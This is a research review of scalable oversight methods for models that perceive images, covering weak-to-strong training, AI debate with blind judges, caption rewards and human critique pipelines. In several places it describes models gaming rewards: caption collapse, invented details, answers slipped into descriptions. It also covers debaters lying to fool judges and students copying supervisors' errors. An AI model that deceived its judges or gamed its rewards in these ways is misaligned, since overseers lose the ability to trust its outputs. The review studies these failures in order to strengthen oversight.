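Students can outperform their supervisors partly because random mistakes cancel out. Burns and colleagues showed this with linear probes on science questions, where they could control the mistakes. When they flipped some labels at random, students were substantially more accurate than the labels they learned from. They also tried supervisors of about the same accuracy that were each a probe on some of the student's own internal features, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's mistakes exactly. Those students hardly improved on their supervisors.

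Real supervisors' mistakes aren't random, so something else must stop the student from fitting them. The usual explanation is that the student already learned the right concept in pretraining, and the weak labels only indicate which concept the developer wants. Suppose a network has learned to represent bicycles in much the same way from any angle. If the supervisor labels most bicycles correctly but calls those seen from the front "scooter", the simplest rule that fits most of the labels is to call them all bicycles, and the student would have to learn an exception to copy the mistake.

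In an experiment on language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that fine-tuning a strong model on weak labels made the true concept easier to read from its activations. Linear probes trained with true labels on the original model's activations reached 72% accuracy. Probes trained with true labels after the model had been fine-tuned on weak ones reached 78%, and fine-tuning the whole model on true labels reached 82%. Burns and colleagues relate this to studies of spurious correlations, in which a model learns to use a cue that only happens to accompany the answer, such as grass in pictures of cows. Earlier researchers found that models trained on such biased labels gave biased answers but still represented the right concept well internally. A developer with many weak labels and a few true ones might fine-tune the model on the weak labels, then train a probe on the true ones.

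*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the effect depends on pretraining. It took 154 snapshots of one language model and 317 of another at different points in pretraining, then trained each on preference labels from a 1-billion-parameter supervisor. The earliest snapshots, roughly the first 15 for the Pythia model, did not beat the supervisor. Later ones did, and the gains eventually leveled off. Snapshots also tended to do better when a linear probe could more easily read the right answers from them, but some of that relationship follows from the experiment's design, because the students were themselves linear classifiers on frozen networks.

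Their mathematical model treats the concept as a direction in a space with many dimensions. Pretraining finds the direction in which the data vary most, and the student starts there. If this is close enough to the true direction, training on weak labels pulls the student closer still. The bound on its remaining squared distance from the truth then approaches

$$\frac{7\delta G}{\mu} + \frac{2\phi^2}{\mu^2}$$

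The first term comes from random noise in training, whose size is reflected in *G*, and it shrinks with the learning rate δ. In the second term, φ is the supervisor's systematic bias and μ is the strength of the pull towards the truth. Further training on the same supervisor's labels removes neither term, but halving the bias would cut the second to a quarter. The guarantee doesn't apply if the student starts too far from the truth, and in simulations, students with a poor start never beat their supervisor.

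Pretraining is better seen as the main reason that weak-to-strong gains are large and common in practice than as a requirement for them. Yao and colleagues overstate the evidence when they call it fundamentally necessary. They acknowledge that other theoretical work has found students beating supervisors without it, for example when strong regularization keeps the student simple. The CIFAR-100 students of Guo and colleagues also appear to have been trained from scratch.

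### Concepts that nobody has described

If weak labels work by pointing to a concept, the student must already have the concept, so it matters that the language models in these experiments had read text showing the skills being tested. Burns and colleagues call this pretraining leakage and list it as one of two ways their experiments differ from supervising a superhuman model.

In the ImageNet experiment, DINO models were trained without category labels, yet AlexNet's labels brought out a good part of what they could do. This matters for superhuman perception because it shows that a network can acquire a usable concept from images without anyone describing it. It doesn't show that a network can acquire a concept that people lack. People photograph things they notice and have names for, and they chose the ImageNet photographs to show such things. Human categories can therefore shape a collection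 of images even after someone removes the labels.

In the mathematical model of Yao and colleagues, pretraining helps if the concept stands out in the data. Dogs and bicycles account for much of the difference between photographs, but an early tumor may change a scan far less than the patient's build or the make of the scanner does. A network could learn a great deal about scans and still represent the tumor too faintly for training on weak labels to pick it out. This worry is an inference from a simplified model, and a network trained on enough scans might represent faint signs well. None of the vision experiments tested whether the problem occurs.

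Radiologists could instead label only the cancers they can see and hope that the student extends the concept to those they can't. Burns and colleagues tried something similar with chess, training models on true solutions to easy puzzles and testing them on hard ones. The models improved on puzzles somewhat harder than the training set, but on the hardest, rated above 2,000, they did no better than before training and sometimes slightly worse. On language tasks, training on the easiest questions worked much better, although the difficulty ratings came from GPT-4 and were noisy. Some concepts therefore seem to extend well from easy cases to hard ones, but a supervisor who can't label any hard cases would struggle to tell whether a particular concept does.

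### Copying the supervisor's mistakes

The other difference that Burns and colleagues identify is how easily the strong model can imitate its supervisor. A future model that has learned from people will probably be very good at predicting them, so it could easily become a human simulator. The strong models in their experiments had no comparable practice at predicting weak models.

Even so, the students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. On a yes-or-no task, a perfect student agrees with its supervisor as often as the supervisor is right. Burns and colleagues often found noticeably more agreement than that. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, accuracy in reward modeling often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. Stopping training at peak accuracy would have raised PGR by about 5 percentage points in reward modeling and 15 on the language tasks,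 but finding that peak requires true labels.

Copying seems to decrease with scale, since larger students agreed less with their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did. This is encouraging if the mistakes remain hard to predict. Burns and colleagues tested mistakes that were easy to predict by writing the supervisor's answer into the question, where the student could simply copy it. Students then improved very little on the supervisor. When the researchers gave wrong labels to the longest questions, so that the mistakes followed a simple pattern, students learned the mistakes much faster.

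Radiologists' mistakes on the scans may also follow a simple pattern. If radiologists call a scan normal whenever the signs of cancer are faint, a student that can detect faint signs can reproduce their labels just by reporting cancer only when the signs are strong. AlexNet's mistakes on ImageNet probably don't follow such a simple rule, so the good results with AlexNet could be a poor guide to what would happen with radiologists.

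The confidence term is a second reply, because it reduced copying in the language experiments and helped even when copying was easy. It has been less dependable with images. In the CLIP experiments, a linear probe trained with it scored 18.4% on infographics, against the supervisor's 31.7%, and 30.6% on quick drawings, against the supervisor's 46.7%. This is probably because the term reinforces the student's first guesses, which helps only if those guesses are good. In the language experiments, Burns and colleagues also set the term to assume the correct balance of yes and no answers, which nobody knows for a disease that people often miss.

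Burns and colleagues suggest using human supervisors to check whether the differences matter, for example by having third graders label data for the strongest models. With images, researchers could have adults label blurred photographs, then train the student on the sharp originals with those labels. The adults would make human mistakes in a simple pattern, missing whatever is small or faint, and anyone could determine the true labels by looking at the originals.

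## Debate and questioning experiments with a judge who cannot see the image

Blurring a photograph hides some detail from a supervisor but leaves most of the scene visible. In experiments with a blind judge, only the models see the whole image, so the judge must rely on what they tell it or show it to reach the truth.

### Debating a digit the judge has barely seen

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game for two AI systems and a judge. Both systems answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. Irving and colleagues hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, which would make honesty the best strategy even for systems that know far more than the judge.

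They are hopeful because a debate can narrow a large disagreement to a small one. Their example is counting prime numbers, but the method works equally well for counting cars in a year of traffic footage. One debater gives a total for the year and one for each half. If the yearly total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong, and the opponent says which. They divide that half in the same way, and after at most 20 divisions they disagree about a single minute, which the judge can watch. A random sample would probably miss an error confined to one minute, but an opponent who has counted correctly leads the judge to it. The method still needs a judge who can count the cars in that minute.

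To test a judge who knows less than the debaters, Irving and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Both debaters saw the whole digit. One had to argue for the true digit and the other for a false one. They took turns revealing pixels to the judge, four or six in total. The judge was a small neural network trained on labeled digits to identify them from a few randomly chosen pixels. The table shows how often the debater arguing for the true digit won, averaged over which debater went first.

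| Pixels revealed | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar not committed | Debate, liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The commitment rule made a large difference. Without it, the judge chose among all ten digits, and the liar won if the judge chose any wrong one. If the digit was a 7, the liar could reveal pixels from the stem, which fit a 1, a 4 or a 9 about as well, and win if the judge picked any of those three. With the rule, the liar had to name a false digit before anyone revealed a pixel, and the judge chose only between the two named digits. If the liar named 1, the honest debater could reveal the left end of the 7's top bar, where a 1 has no ink.

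The rule also made the judge's task easier by narrowing the choice from ten digits to two, so 88.9% isn't directly comparable with 59.4%. However, an image counted as a success only if the honest debater won against all nine possible lies. The fairest measure of what debate added is the result without the rule, where the judge still chose among ten digits and debate raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points with four pixels and 15 with six.

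The debaters were search programs that could test their moves on the judge thousands of times, so the dishonest ones played about as well as the game allowed. Debaters could choose which pixels to show but could not invent any. Irving and colleagues consider this constraint essential, because a debate about whether a coin landed heads is useless if the judge never sees the coin.

Even with this rule, the outcome depends on what the debaters can show. The successful lies mostly involved 8 and 9, such as calling a 5 an 8. Most of the ink in a 5 could also belong to an 8. An honest debater could have refuted the lie by revealing a blank pixel where an 8 needs ink, but debaters could reveal only pixels with ink.

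Irving and colleagues also built a version for people, in which two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue in words before a judge who can't see it. Each player may reveal one pixel. One pixel shows very little, but the threat of revealing it is useful because if a player falsely says a certain point is green, the opponent can reveal that point and win. A player who lies must also keep the lie consistent with the rest of the picture. For example, a player who explains a cat's green eye as a blade of grass must then explain why there is no green above or below it. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie in informal games, but they reported no formal results.

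### One adviser or two debaters

A developer could spend less by having a single model advise the judge. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared this arrangement, called consultancy, with debate on nine tasks. Only one task used images. It consisted of college-level questions about pictures and diagrams from the MMMU collection, each cut down to two answer options. Gemini Pro 1.5 was the only model in the study that accepted images, so it served as debater, adviser and judge. The judge also saw the picture, so this task did not test a blind or weaker judge.

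The researchers assigned the adviser the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed the adviser would score 50%. According to the main text, consultancy did significantly worse than the other methods on the image task, but an appendix reports no significant difference between consultancy and debate on that task. Debate also did not differ significantly from having the judge answer without help (p = 0.11). These results are weak evidence for or against debate, because they come from one image task and the judge was as capable as the debaters.

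The more useful comparison between debate and a lone adviser covers cases in which the model argued for the answer it would have chosen itself, which was right 71% of the time on the image task. Across the study, judges tended to agree with a lone adviser whether it was right or wrong. When a second model argued the other side, judges caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected more of the right ones, and overall accuracy on the image task was about the same. Catching wrong answers may matter more in training, because a model rewarded for convincing a credulous judge becomes more confident in its mistakes.

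In some of the text tasks, the debaters read an article that the judge could not see. They could quote from it, and software marked each quotation as verified if it appeared in the article. All but the weakest judge did better with debate than when answering without the article, and better still when they read the article themselves. Kenton and colleagues note that in earlier experiments by Akbir Khan and others, verified quotations alone helped the judge more than quotations with arguments. The benefit of debate therefore seems to have come mainly from the quotations, which debaters could select but not invent, like the pixels in the digit game.

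### A judge who reads only descriptions

Adhikari and Lapata (2025), in *Debating for Better Reasoning*, showed the judge no part of the image. Their debaters were four open vision-language models with about 7 billion parameters each. When two of them gave different answers, each defended its own for two rounds. The judge, a text-only model, then read the arguments and each debater's description of the image, and chose an answer. The questions came from MMMU, from MathVista, which tests mathematics with figures, and from MME, which asks yes-or-no questions about perception and knowledge.

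The table covers only questions on which the named model disagreed with another. The last two columns give the accuracy of the judge's answers.

| Model | Its own answers | Judge with a single adviser | Judge after a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B-O | 30.7% | 46.5% | 59.3% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 37.7% | 51.7% | 58.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2% | 55.3% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0% | 59.9% | 60.5% |

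Siding with one of the two debaters at random would have given the judge about 42% accuracy, the average of the models' own accuracies. After debates, the judge averaged 59%, so it was getting useful information from text alone. The improvement over the best debater, Qwen2.5-VL, is smaller. On questions where Qwen2.5-VL and its opponent disagreed, always believing Qwen2.5-VL would have given 55.0% accuracy, compared with 60.5% for the judge. Adhikari and Lapata report that accuracy fell for some very unequal pairs, such as Molmo-7B-O and Qwen2.5-VL on MME.

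It is less clear how the judge did it. The judge had 32 billion parameters and came from a family of models trained to reason, so on MMMU and MathVista it may have been better at science or mathematics than the debaters. Models can also answer many image questions without the image, and the reported accuracies include no figure for the judge working from the questions alone. If the debaters read a diagram correctly but reasoned badly about it, a judge that reasons well could work out the answer from their descriptions. That would be useful, but it would not show that the judge can tell when a model has misreported what is in an image.

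The judge was instructed to look for signs of misreporting. It had to rate each premise for relevance, plausibility and credibility, and check whether a debater's premises contradicted that debater's own description. These checks can expose a careless falsehood, but the judge was also told to treat detail as a mark of credibility, and a model can invent details. The instructions included a rule that debaters could use only premises observed in the image, but nothing enforced it.

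Adhikari and Lapata then trained vision-language models on explanations extracted from the verdicts of the judge, which could not see the images. They used no answer key, and they tested each model on a dataset whose debates it had not trained on. This training improved LLaVA 1.5 7B from 45.3% to 52.1% on average over the three datasets, and LLaVA-OneVision from 63.2% to 67.5%.

The students' improvement can't have come only from picking up the larger model's way of reasoning. The same judge also wrote explanations after hearing a single adviser, and training on those lowered LLaVA 1.5's average to 43.4%, so the quality of what the judge heard evidently mattered. But LLaVA 1.5's largest gain from the debates was on MathVista, from 33.7% to 44.4%, so better reasoning probably accounts for a good part of the improvement. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a blind judge can teach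 reasoning about images than that it can teach accurate perception. Adhikari and Lapata warn that an eloquent model with a hallucinated description could mislead the judge, and they suggest giving the judge partial access to the image.

### Rewarding descriptions that are enough to answer questions

A blind model can also provide a training signal without any argument. Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *CapRL*, trained a vision-language model to write image captions and gave each caption to a text-only model with 3 billion parameters. The text-only model then answered multiple-choice questions about the image using only the caption. The caption's reward is the share of those answers that are correct:

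$$R(c) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[M(c,q_k)=a_k\right]$$

Here *c* is the caption, *M*(*c*, *q<sub>k</sub>*) is the text-only model's answer to question *q<sub>k</sub>*, and *a<sub>k</sub>* is the answer in the key. If a caption of the town square leaves out the clock, the text-only model has no basis for answering a question about the time. The reward therefore favors captions that include more of the image, unlike RLAIF-V's score.

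The answer key came from Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a large model that saw the images. A 3-billion-parameter model from the same family filtered the questions, keeping only those it answered correctly with the image and incorrectly without it. This removed questions that could be answered from general knowledge. But the student started from this same small model, so the filter also removed most questions about details the student could not make out. The training therefore mostly taught the student to write down what it could already see. For example, if the large model could read a clock and the small one could not, the filter would usually have removed a question about it. If both misread the clock in the same way, the question could have stayed in with a wrong answer.

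A text-only model answered benchmark questions from the captions. It averaged 39.9% with the untrained student's captions and 48.3% with the trained student's, the same as with captions from the 72-billion-parameter model. On infographics, its score rose from 40.2% to 64.8%. This test is nearly the same as the training reward, so it shows that the captions became more useful for answering questions, but not that everything in them was true.

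Xing and colleagues also tried rewards from AI judges that could see the image. One judge's rewards favored short captions, and the student's output shrank to just ":description". The other's favored long ones, and the student produced long passages unrelated to the image. They conclude that such judges are a fundamentally unreliable source of rewards. RLAIF-V is a counterexample, since its labeler also saw the image, but the labeler judged one claim at a time and a filter controlled the length of answers.

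In *Vision-SR1*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) had a model check its own descriptions. Given an image and a question, the model wrote a description, reasoned about it and answered. It then answered the question again from its description, without the image. It received one reward if the first answer was right and another if the second was, so training still required the correct answers.

| Base model | Before training | Reward for the answer only | With the description reward as well |
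|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 35.5% | 47.1% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.5% | 50.7% | 52.2% |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 44.4% | 46.0% | 49.5% |

For the two Qwen models, most of the improvement came from rewarding correct answers, and the description reward added less than 2 points. Li and colleagues also measured how often a model answered correctly even though its description contained too little to support the answer. The description reward lowered this rate only slightly, from 10.4% to 9.4% for the 3B model and from 10.1% to 9.8% for the 7B model.

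They call a description faithful if it leads to the right answer, but it can do that without describing the image. The model knows the question when it writes the description, so it could just include the answer and earn the reward. The captioner in CapRL can't do this because it never sees the questions.

### Sufficient for the questions but false elsewhere

CapRL's reward depends on a caption only through the answers to questions about the image, so a false claim that doesn't change any answer doesn't affect the reward. Suppose a caption correctly says that a clock shows 3:55 and that two people are sitting on a bench, but also mentions a dog that isn't there. If the questions are only about the clock and the people, the caption still earns the full reward.

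The reward can also encourage guessing. Suppose a question has four options, and the student is 50% sure of the relevant detail. If the student leaves the detail out, the text-only model guesses and is right 25% of the time. If the student states its best guess as fact, the text-only model is right 50% of the time. Under these assumptions, the student gets a higher average reward by stating anything that is more than 25% likely to be true.

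Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) observed this kind of failure in *CCCaption*. When they trained a captioner only to answer questions, the reward kept rising, but the captions became markedly less accurate late in training. They attribute the drop in accuracy to invented details that none of the questions covered.

Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) tested CapRL's published 3B model in *BalCapRL* and got more favorable results. The model's captions were about three times as long as the untrained model's, but they scored higher on a measure that combines correctness with coverage (48.6 against 43.3), so much of the added text must have been true. They did worse when a judge compared them with other models' captions. Tang and colleagues found the opposite in a similar comparison, so the preference results don't settle whether the captions are better overall.

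The proposed fixes all reintroduce a judge with access to the image. Tang and colleagues add a claim-by-claim check against the image, much as in RLAIF-V. Ye and colleagues do the same but count only claims about things a person could point to in the picture. The reward model in *VCap* (2026) compares the caption with the image and uses a reference caption only as an aid. These are sensible ways to train a captioner, but only for claims that can be checked by looking at the image.

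### What the judge holds that nobody can fake

The designs differ most in what evidence reaches the judge without depending on the honesty of the models it is judging.

| Design | What the judge receives | What the models cannot fake |
|---|---|---|
| Digit debate | Two claimed digits and four or six pixels | The position and value of each pixel |
| Debate about an article | Arguments and quotations | Verified quotations |
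| Image debate with Gemini Pro 1.5 | Arguments and the whole image | The image |
| Debate before a text-only judge | Arguments and two descriptions | Nothing from the image |
| CapRL | A caption and questions | An answer key from a larger model that saw the image |
| Vision-SR1 | The model's own description and a question | An answer key from existing datasets |

The text-only judge's only safeguard in the debates is that neither debater controls what the other says. This helps if the model that is wrong also argues badly or contradicts itself. But Adhikari and Lapata did not train their debaters to win, and training a model to win the judge's verdicts could teach it to write detailed, consistent false descriptions. The digit debate has already passed a test of this kind, since its liars searched for the moves most likely to fool the judge.

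The answer keys also withstand pressure from the student, but someone has to supply them. They can reward a model only for reporting what another model or person has already established about an image and included in the key.

### When the revealed pixels mean nothing to the judge

Suppose two systems debate whether a normal-looking scan shows early pancreatic cancer, and a radiologist is the judge. One reveals a patch of the scan, *e*, as evidence of cancer. The radiologist can confirm that the patch is genuine. What it should do to the radiologist's opinion depends on the last factor in Bayes' rule:

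$$\frac{P(\text{cancer}\mid e)}{P(\text{no cancer}\mid e)}=\frac{P(\text{cancer})}{P(\text{no cancer})}\times\frac{P(e\mid\text{cancer})}{P(e\mid\text{no cancer})}$$

If such patches are ten times as common in people with cancer, finding one raises the odds of cancer tenfold. But a radiologist who doesn't recognize the sign has no basis for thinking it is more or less common in people with cancer, so the odds stay the same. The judge in the digit debate could use the pixels because it had trained on digits with their true labels, whereas the radiologist has had no such training on signs that nobody can see. If the signal is spread over the whole scan, even a trained judge might learn little from a small patch.

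Looking for contradictions also helps less here. In the game with the cat, the lie about the grass had to fit surrounding details that the judge could understand. On a scan that looks normal, both "cancer" and "no cancer" may fit everything the radiologist can make out. The debaters could combine many weak signs and state their confidence in each. Irving and colleagues suggest this for arguments about probabilities, but acknowledge that people often find such arguments hard to judge.

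They also want judges to reward a debater who admits that a question can't be settled and successfully argues why. In the scan debate, this might stop the radiologist from mistaking the more persuasive argument for evidence, but the radiologist still would not know whether the patient has cancer.

The debaters could instead argue about what the patch means. One might say that the same pattern appears in 30% of earlier scans from people who later developed the disease and in 2% of other scans. The radiologist can't check this by looking at the patient's scan but could check it against hospital records, if the debaters can't alter those records and there are enough past cases to estimate both percentages.

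## Studies of people supervising what models see

AI models were the judges in most of the experiments so far. People should do better with ordinary photographs and video, because they usually see more in them than current models do. But they may need months of training before they can check a detailed description of a six-second clip.

### Critiquing captions of video

Cen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, wanted very detailed captions for short clips from films, games, commercials and amateur video. People write such captions slowly, and models get the details wrong, so the researchers divided the work between people and models in a procedure they call CHAI (critique-based human-AI oversight).

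A trained person first labels the clip's visual features, choosing from a list of about 200 that includes camera shake and fisheye lenses. A model such as Gemini 2.5 Pro uses the labels to draft five captions, which cover the clip's subjects, scene, motion, spatial layout and camera work. A person then compares each draft with the clip and writes a critique explaining what is wrong or missing and how to fix it. In one example, the draft described a diver as bending his legs. The person wrote that his legs stay straight, that he turns in the air to face the camera, and that the clip later shows him under water. The model rewrites the caption to follow the critique, and the person revises the critique until the new caption is accurate. A reviewer then checks the critique and the caption. The model does all the rewriting, whereas in RLHF-V people corrected the text themselves.

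Cen and colleagues present this as scalable oversight because models already write more fluently than most people. But the annotators were weaker than the model only at writing. They saw the clips better than it did, and everything they corrected was plainly visible.

### Learning to check what is in plain view

The researchers recruited mainly video professionals, such as filmmakers and motion designers. More than 600 applied. They took multiple-choice exams covering over 150 clips, and about 30 scored above 90%. These people began by labeling visual features, and only those with a good record over more than 300 clips could move on to captions. About 20 did, and about 8 of them became reviewers. Annotators earned bonuses for work without errors, and reviewers earned bonuses for valid corrections. New annotators typically needed 1.5 to 3 months of paid training to reach 90% accuracy. This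 training was the project's largest cost and the main reason the dataset stopped at about 4,000 clips.

Captions by untrained crowdworkers show why the training was necessary. The workers' only instructions were to describe the subject, background, motion and camera in detail. One wrote of a "circular tower" because a fisheye lens had bent the outline of an ordinary building. Others called a shot of a whole person a close-up. One described a dolly zoom, in which the camera moves while zooming the opposite way, as a "weird warping effect". Someone who doesn't know what a dolly zoom is can notice the odd effect but can't tell whether the term in a caption is correct.

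Trained people also need common rules. If a man facing the camera moves to his left, he moves towards the right of the frame, so two careful viewers can see the same movement and disagree about whether the caption should say left or right. A few motivated people without a film background, including some of the researchers, reached a professional standard after more than three months of training. Whether a supervisor can check a claim by looking therefore depends on their training as well as on the image.

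An appendix gives ratings of the captions on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means that nothing needs changing:

| Captions | Overall | Spatial layout | Camera work | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained crowdworkers | 3.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 110 words |
| Model drafts using people's labels | 3.9 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 395 words |
| After critiques and review | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 405 words |

Cen and colleagues cite this appendix as a user study showing that critiquing captions is more accurate and efficient than editing them by hand. The ratings don't test that directly, because the hand-edited captions, which scored 4.0, describe different videos, and Cen and colleagues warn against comparing scores across datasets. In a separate log, CHAI took about 15 minutes per clip, the same as crowdworkers took to write their much shorter captions. That time probably excludes labeling visual features,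 which happened on a separate platform.

The perfect score should also be treated with some caution, because the raters were the project's own best annotators, applying the standards they had been trained to meet. The published examples still contain slips. The diver's final caption keeps a remark about his "athletic form", although the guidelines exclude subjective comments. Another caption places one man on the far left and a second man "to his left", which can't be right if both phrases refer to the frame.

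### What the critiques taught a model

The project produced about 20,000 sets, each containing a draft caption, a critique and a revised caption. Cen and colleagues held back 5,000 sets for testing and trained Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, on the rest. They scored its captions and critiques with BLEU-4, which measures how many short runs of words a text shares with a reference. They also tested how often it rated the revised caption above the draft, which random guessing would do 50% of the time.

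| Model | Captions (BLEU-4) | Rated the revision higher | Critiques (BLEU-4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, untrained | 3.7 | 38.4% | 1.3 |
| Trained on captions only | 12.0 | 50.9% | 5.5 |
| Trained on captions, preferences and critiques | 18.2 | 89.8% | 41.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.2 | 62.0% | 3.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.1 | 49.9% | 3.3 |

The trained model beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by a wide margin, but the caption scores exaggerate how much better it sees. The reference captions came from the same procedure as the training data, so the trained model had learned their style and conventions as well as their content. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 6.2 on captions, but human raters gave the drafts it helped write 3.9 out of 5 when it had people's labels.

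The preference results are better evidence that the model learned to find errors. Training on captions alone left it at chance, and adding the preferences and critiques brought it to 89.8%. Some of that gain could still come from the model recognizing how drafts are typically worded, without checking the clip.

To test how much the quality of the critiques mattered, Cen and colleagues trained the same model on worse ones. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to add false corrections, remove necessary ones, or delete the part that explained how to fix an error. They also tried critiques that Gemini wrote itself.

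| Critiques used in training | Rated the revision higher |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, without the video | 44.5% |
| People's critiques with false corrections | 47.1% |
| People's critiques with corrections missing | 56.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the video | 62.0% |
| People's critiques without the fixes | 67.2% |
| People's critiques before review | 73.1% |
| People's critiques after review | 89.8% |

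The critiques that Gemini wrote after watching the video were much less useful than those of trained people. In RLAIF-V, an AI labeler was good enough to reduce false mentions of common objects, but an AI critic did much worse with left and right, movement and camera work. In the last two rows, the reviewers' corrections added almost 17 points, even though the annotators had passed demanding exams and trained for months. Part of this gain may come from the test itself, since the reviewers had also approved the captions that counted as correct.

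### Ruling out answers one cannot give

CHAI's annotators could correct a caption because they knew the right description. A supervisor who doesn't know the right answer can sometimes still rule out a wrong one. For example, a cardiologist who can't name a patient's disease may be certain it isn't a heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure an AI system's accuracy from such answers.

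Suppose each question has *K* possible answers, each belonging to a different specialist's field. The developer picks a specialist at random and asks whether the answer lies in that field. A "yes" gives the answer, and a "no" rules out one option. The developer then counts how often the system avoided the ruled-out option.

A system that answers correctly always avoids it. A system that answers wrongly has chosen one of the *K* − 1 wrong options, and the specialist has ruled out one of those at random, so it escapes with probability (*K* − 2)/(*K* − 1). If *A* is the system's accuracy and *q* is the share of questions on which it avoids the excluded option, then

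$$q = A + (1-A)\frac{K-2}{K-1}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad A = (K-1)q-(K-2)$$

Suppose there are four possible diagnoses, one each for a heart, lung, kidney and nerve specialist, and the specialists have ruled out one diagnosis in each of 300 cases. If the system avoided the excluded diagnosis in 270 of them, *q* is 0.9 and the estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%. The developer gets this estimate without anyone diagnosing any of the 300 patients.

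The estimate is less precise than one from complete answers. The developer needs 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A* exclusions to match the precision of one complete answer. That is about 3.9 in this example, but 71 if there are 16 options and the system is right 20% of the time.

Yin and colleagues tested the formula on multiple-choice questions, mostly with GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. With 300 exclusions on a medical exam, the estimate averaged 92.7% over three runs, the same as the model's score on the full set of answers. On a mixed set of academic questions, the estimate averaged 77.0% and the full score was 78.0%, but a single run could easily have been 8 points off. The method did badly on a small set of Japanese financial reports that had to be sorted into 16 industries. It estimated accuracy at 10.8%, with an uncertainty of more than 16 points, while complete answers gave 19.4%. In most of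 the tests, combining the exclusions with some complete answers worked better than using either alone.

Yin and colleagues also used the exclusions to improve AI systems. They took two programs that automatically search for better ways to prompt and combine language models, and replaced the usual accuracy score with one based on exclusions. The resulting systems beat hand-designed ones at answering science questions, doing mathematics and classifying medical abstracts. Yin and colleagues tried two versions of the score and reported the better one each time, which may slightly overstate the method's benefit.

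All of these tests used text, and no specialists took part. Yin and colleagues generated the exclusions from answer keys, so none of them ruled out the correct answer. Real specialists would sometimes rule it out, and the formula magnifies such errors. If a system is always right but 5% of the exclusions are wrong, then *q* is 0.95, and with four options the estimated accuracy is 85%. That is 15 percentage points too low, or three times the share of wrong exclusions. Yin and colleagues point to existing methods for handling mistaken and biased exclusions but did not include them in their experiments.

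This weakness matters a great deal for superhuman perception. The method suits problems that are hard because they span several fields, provided each specialist can recognize everything in their own field. But radiologists would have wrongly ruled out many of the early cancers in the Mayo Clinic study, and the estimate would have penalized the AI system for finding them.

### Suggesting where to look again

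A supervisor can sometimes help without excluding anything. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak language model comments on a stronger model's answer without solving the problem or judging whether it is correct. The weak model only has to suggest a direction for revision that isn't misleading. Suppose a model says the clock in a photograph reads 11:20 when it reads 3:55. A critic who can't tell the time could suggest checking which hand is shorter. If the model understands clocks but mixed up the hands, it could then correct itself.

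The researchers first gave the critiques to strong models without retraining them, and the models did better on tests of reasoning and alignment. The improvement depended heavily on the quality of the critiques. They then kept only the better critiques and trained the strong model to answer more like it did with a critic's help. It then scored higher on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Like Yin and colleagues, they worked with text, and their critic was a model instead of a person.

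Critiques can also do harm, because a bad one may persuade a model to abandon a correct answer. If a model starts with accuracy *a*, and revision corrects a share *u* of its wrong answers and spoils a share *d* of its right ones, its new accuracy is

$$a' = a + (1-a)u - ad$$

Suppose revision corrects 30% of wrong answers and makes 5% of right ones wrong. A model that starts at 60% accuracy rises to 69%, but one that starts at 90% falls to 88.5%. As the model improves, it has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to lose, so the critic has to become more reliable.

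A radiologist might tell a system to compare a scan with last year's, which could help even if the radiologist can't see the cancer in either. But a developer would still need correct answers from another source to learn which suggestions help. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* leaves better ways to estimate the quality of critiques to future work.

### Teaching people to see what a model sees

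Another possibility is to give supervisors the perception they lack. Researchers have tried this with photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Eye doctors had examined retinas since the 1800s without knowing that a photograph of one could show the patient's sex. In 2018, Poplin and colleagues, who were studying signs of heart disease, reported that a neural network could identify it from such photographs.

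In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021), Korot, Pontikos and colleagues trained a similar network using software that required no programming. Its area under the curve was 0.93, which means that it correctly ranks a randomly chosen pair of photographs, one of a man's retina and one of a woman's, 93% of the time. It correctly classified 86.5% of the test photographs and 77.0% of another 714 that specialists had judged too poor to use.

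The photographs came from the UK Biobank, a large study of mostly healthy volunteers. On 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, accuracy fell to 78.6%. Nearly all of the drop came from patients with disease in the fovea, the small area that gives the sharpest vision. The network was right for 69.4% of these patients and for 85.4% of the others. Korot and colleagues could discover this only because they had a record of each patient's sex.

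People who know that the network works still don't know what to look for. Eye doctors offered various guesses, including, half-seriously, that it was detecting traces of mascara. In *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) trained their own network, which was 82.9% accurate. To find out what it relied on, they covered one small part of a photograph at a time with a gray square and recorded how much the network's answer changed. The area around the optic disc, where the blood vessels enter the eye, mattered strongly in 80% of the 120 photographs they examined. The center of the macula, which contains the fovea, mattered in about half.

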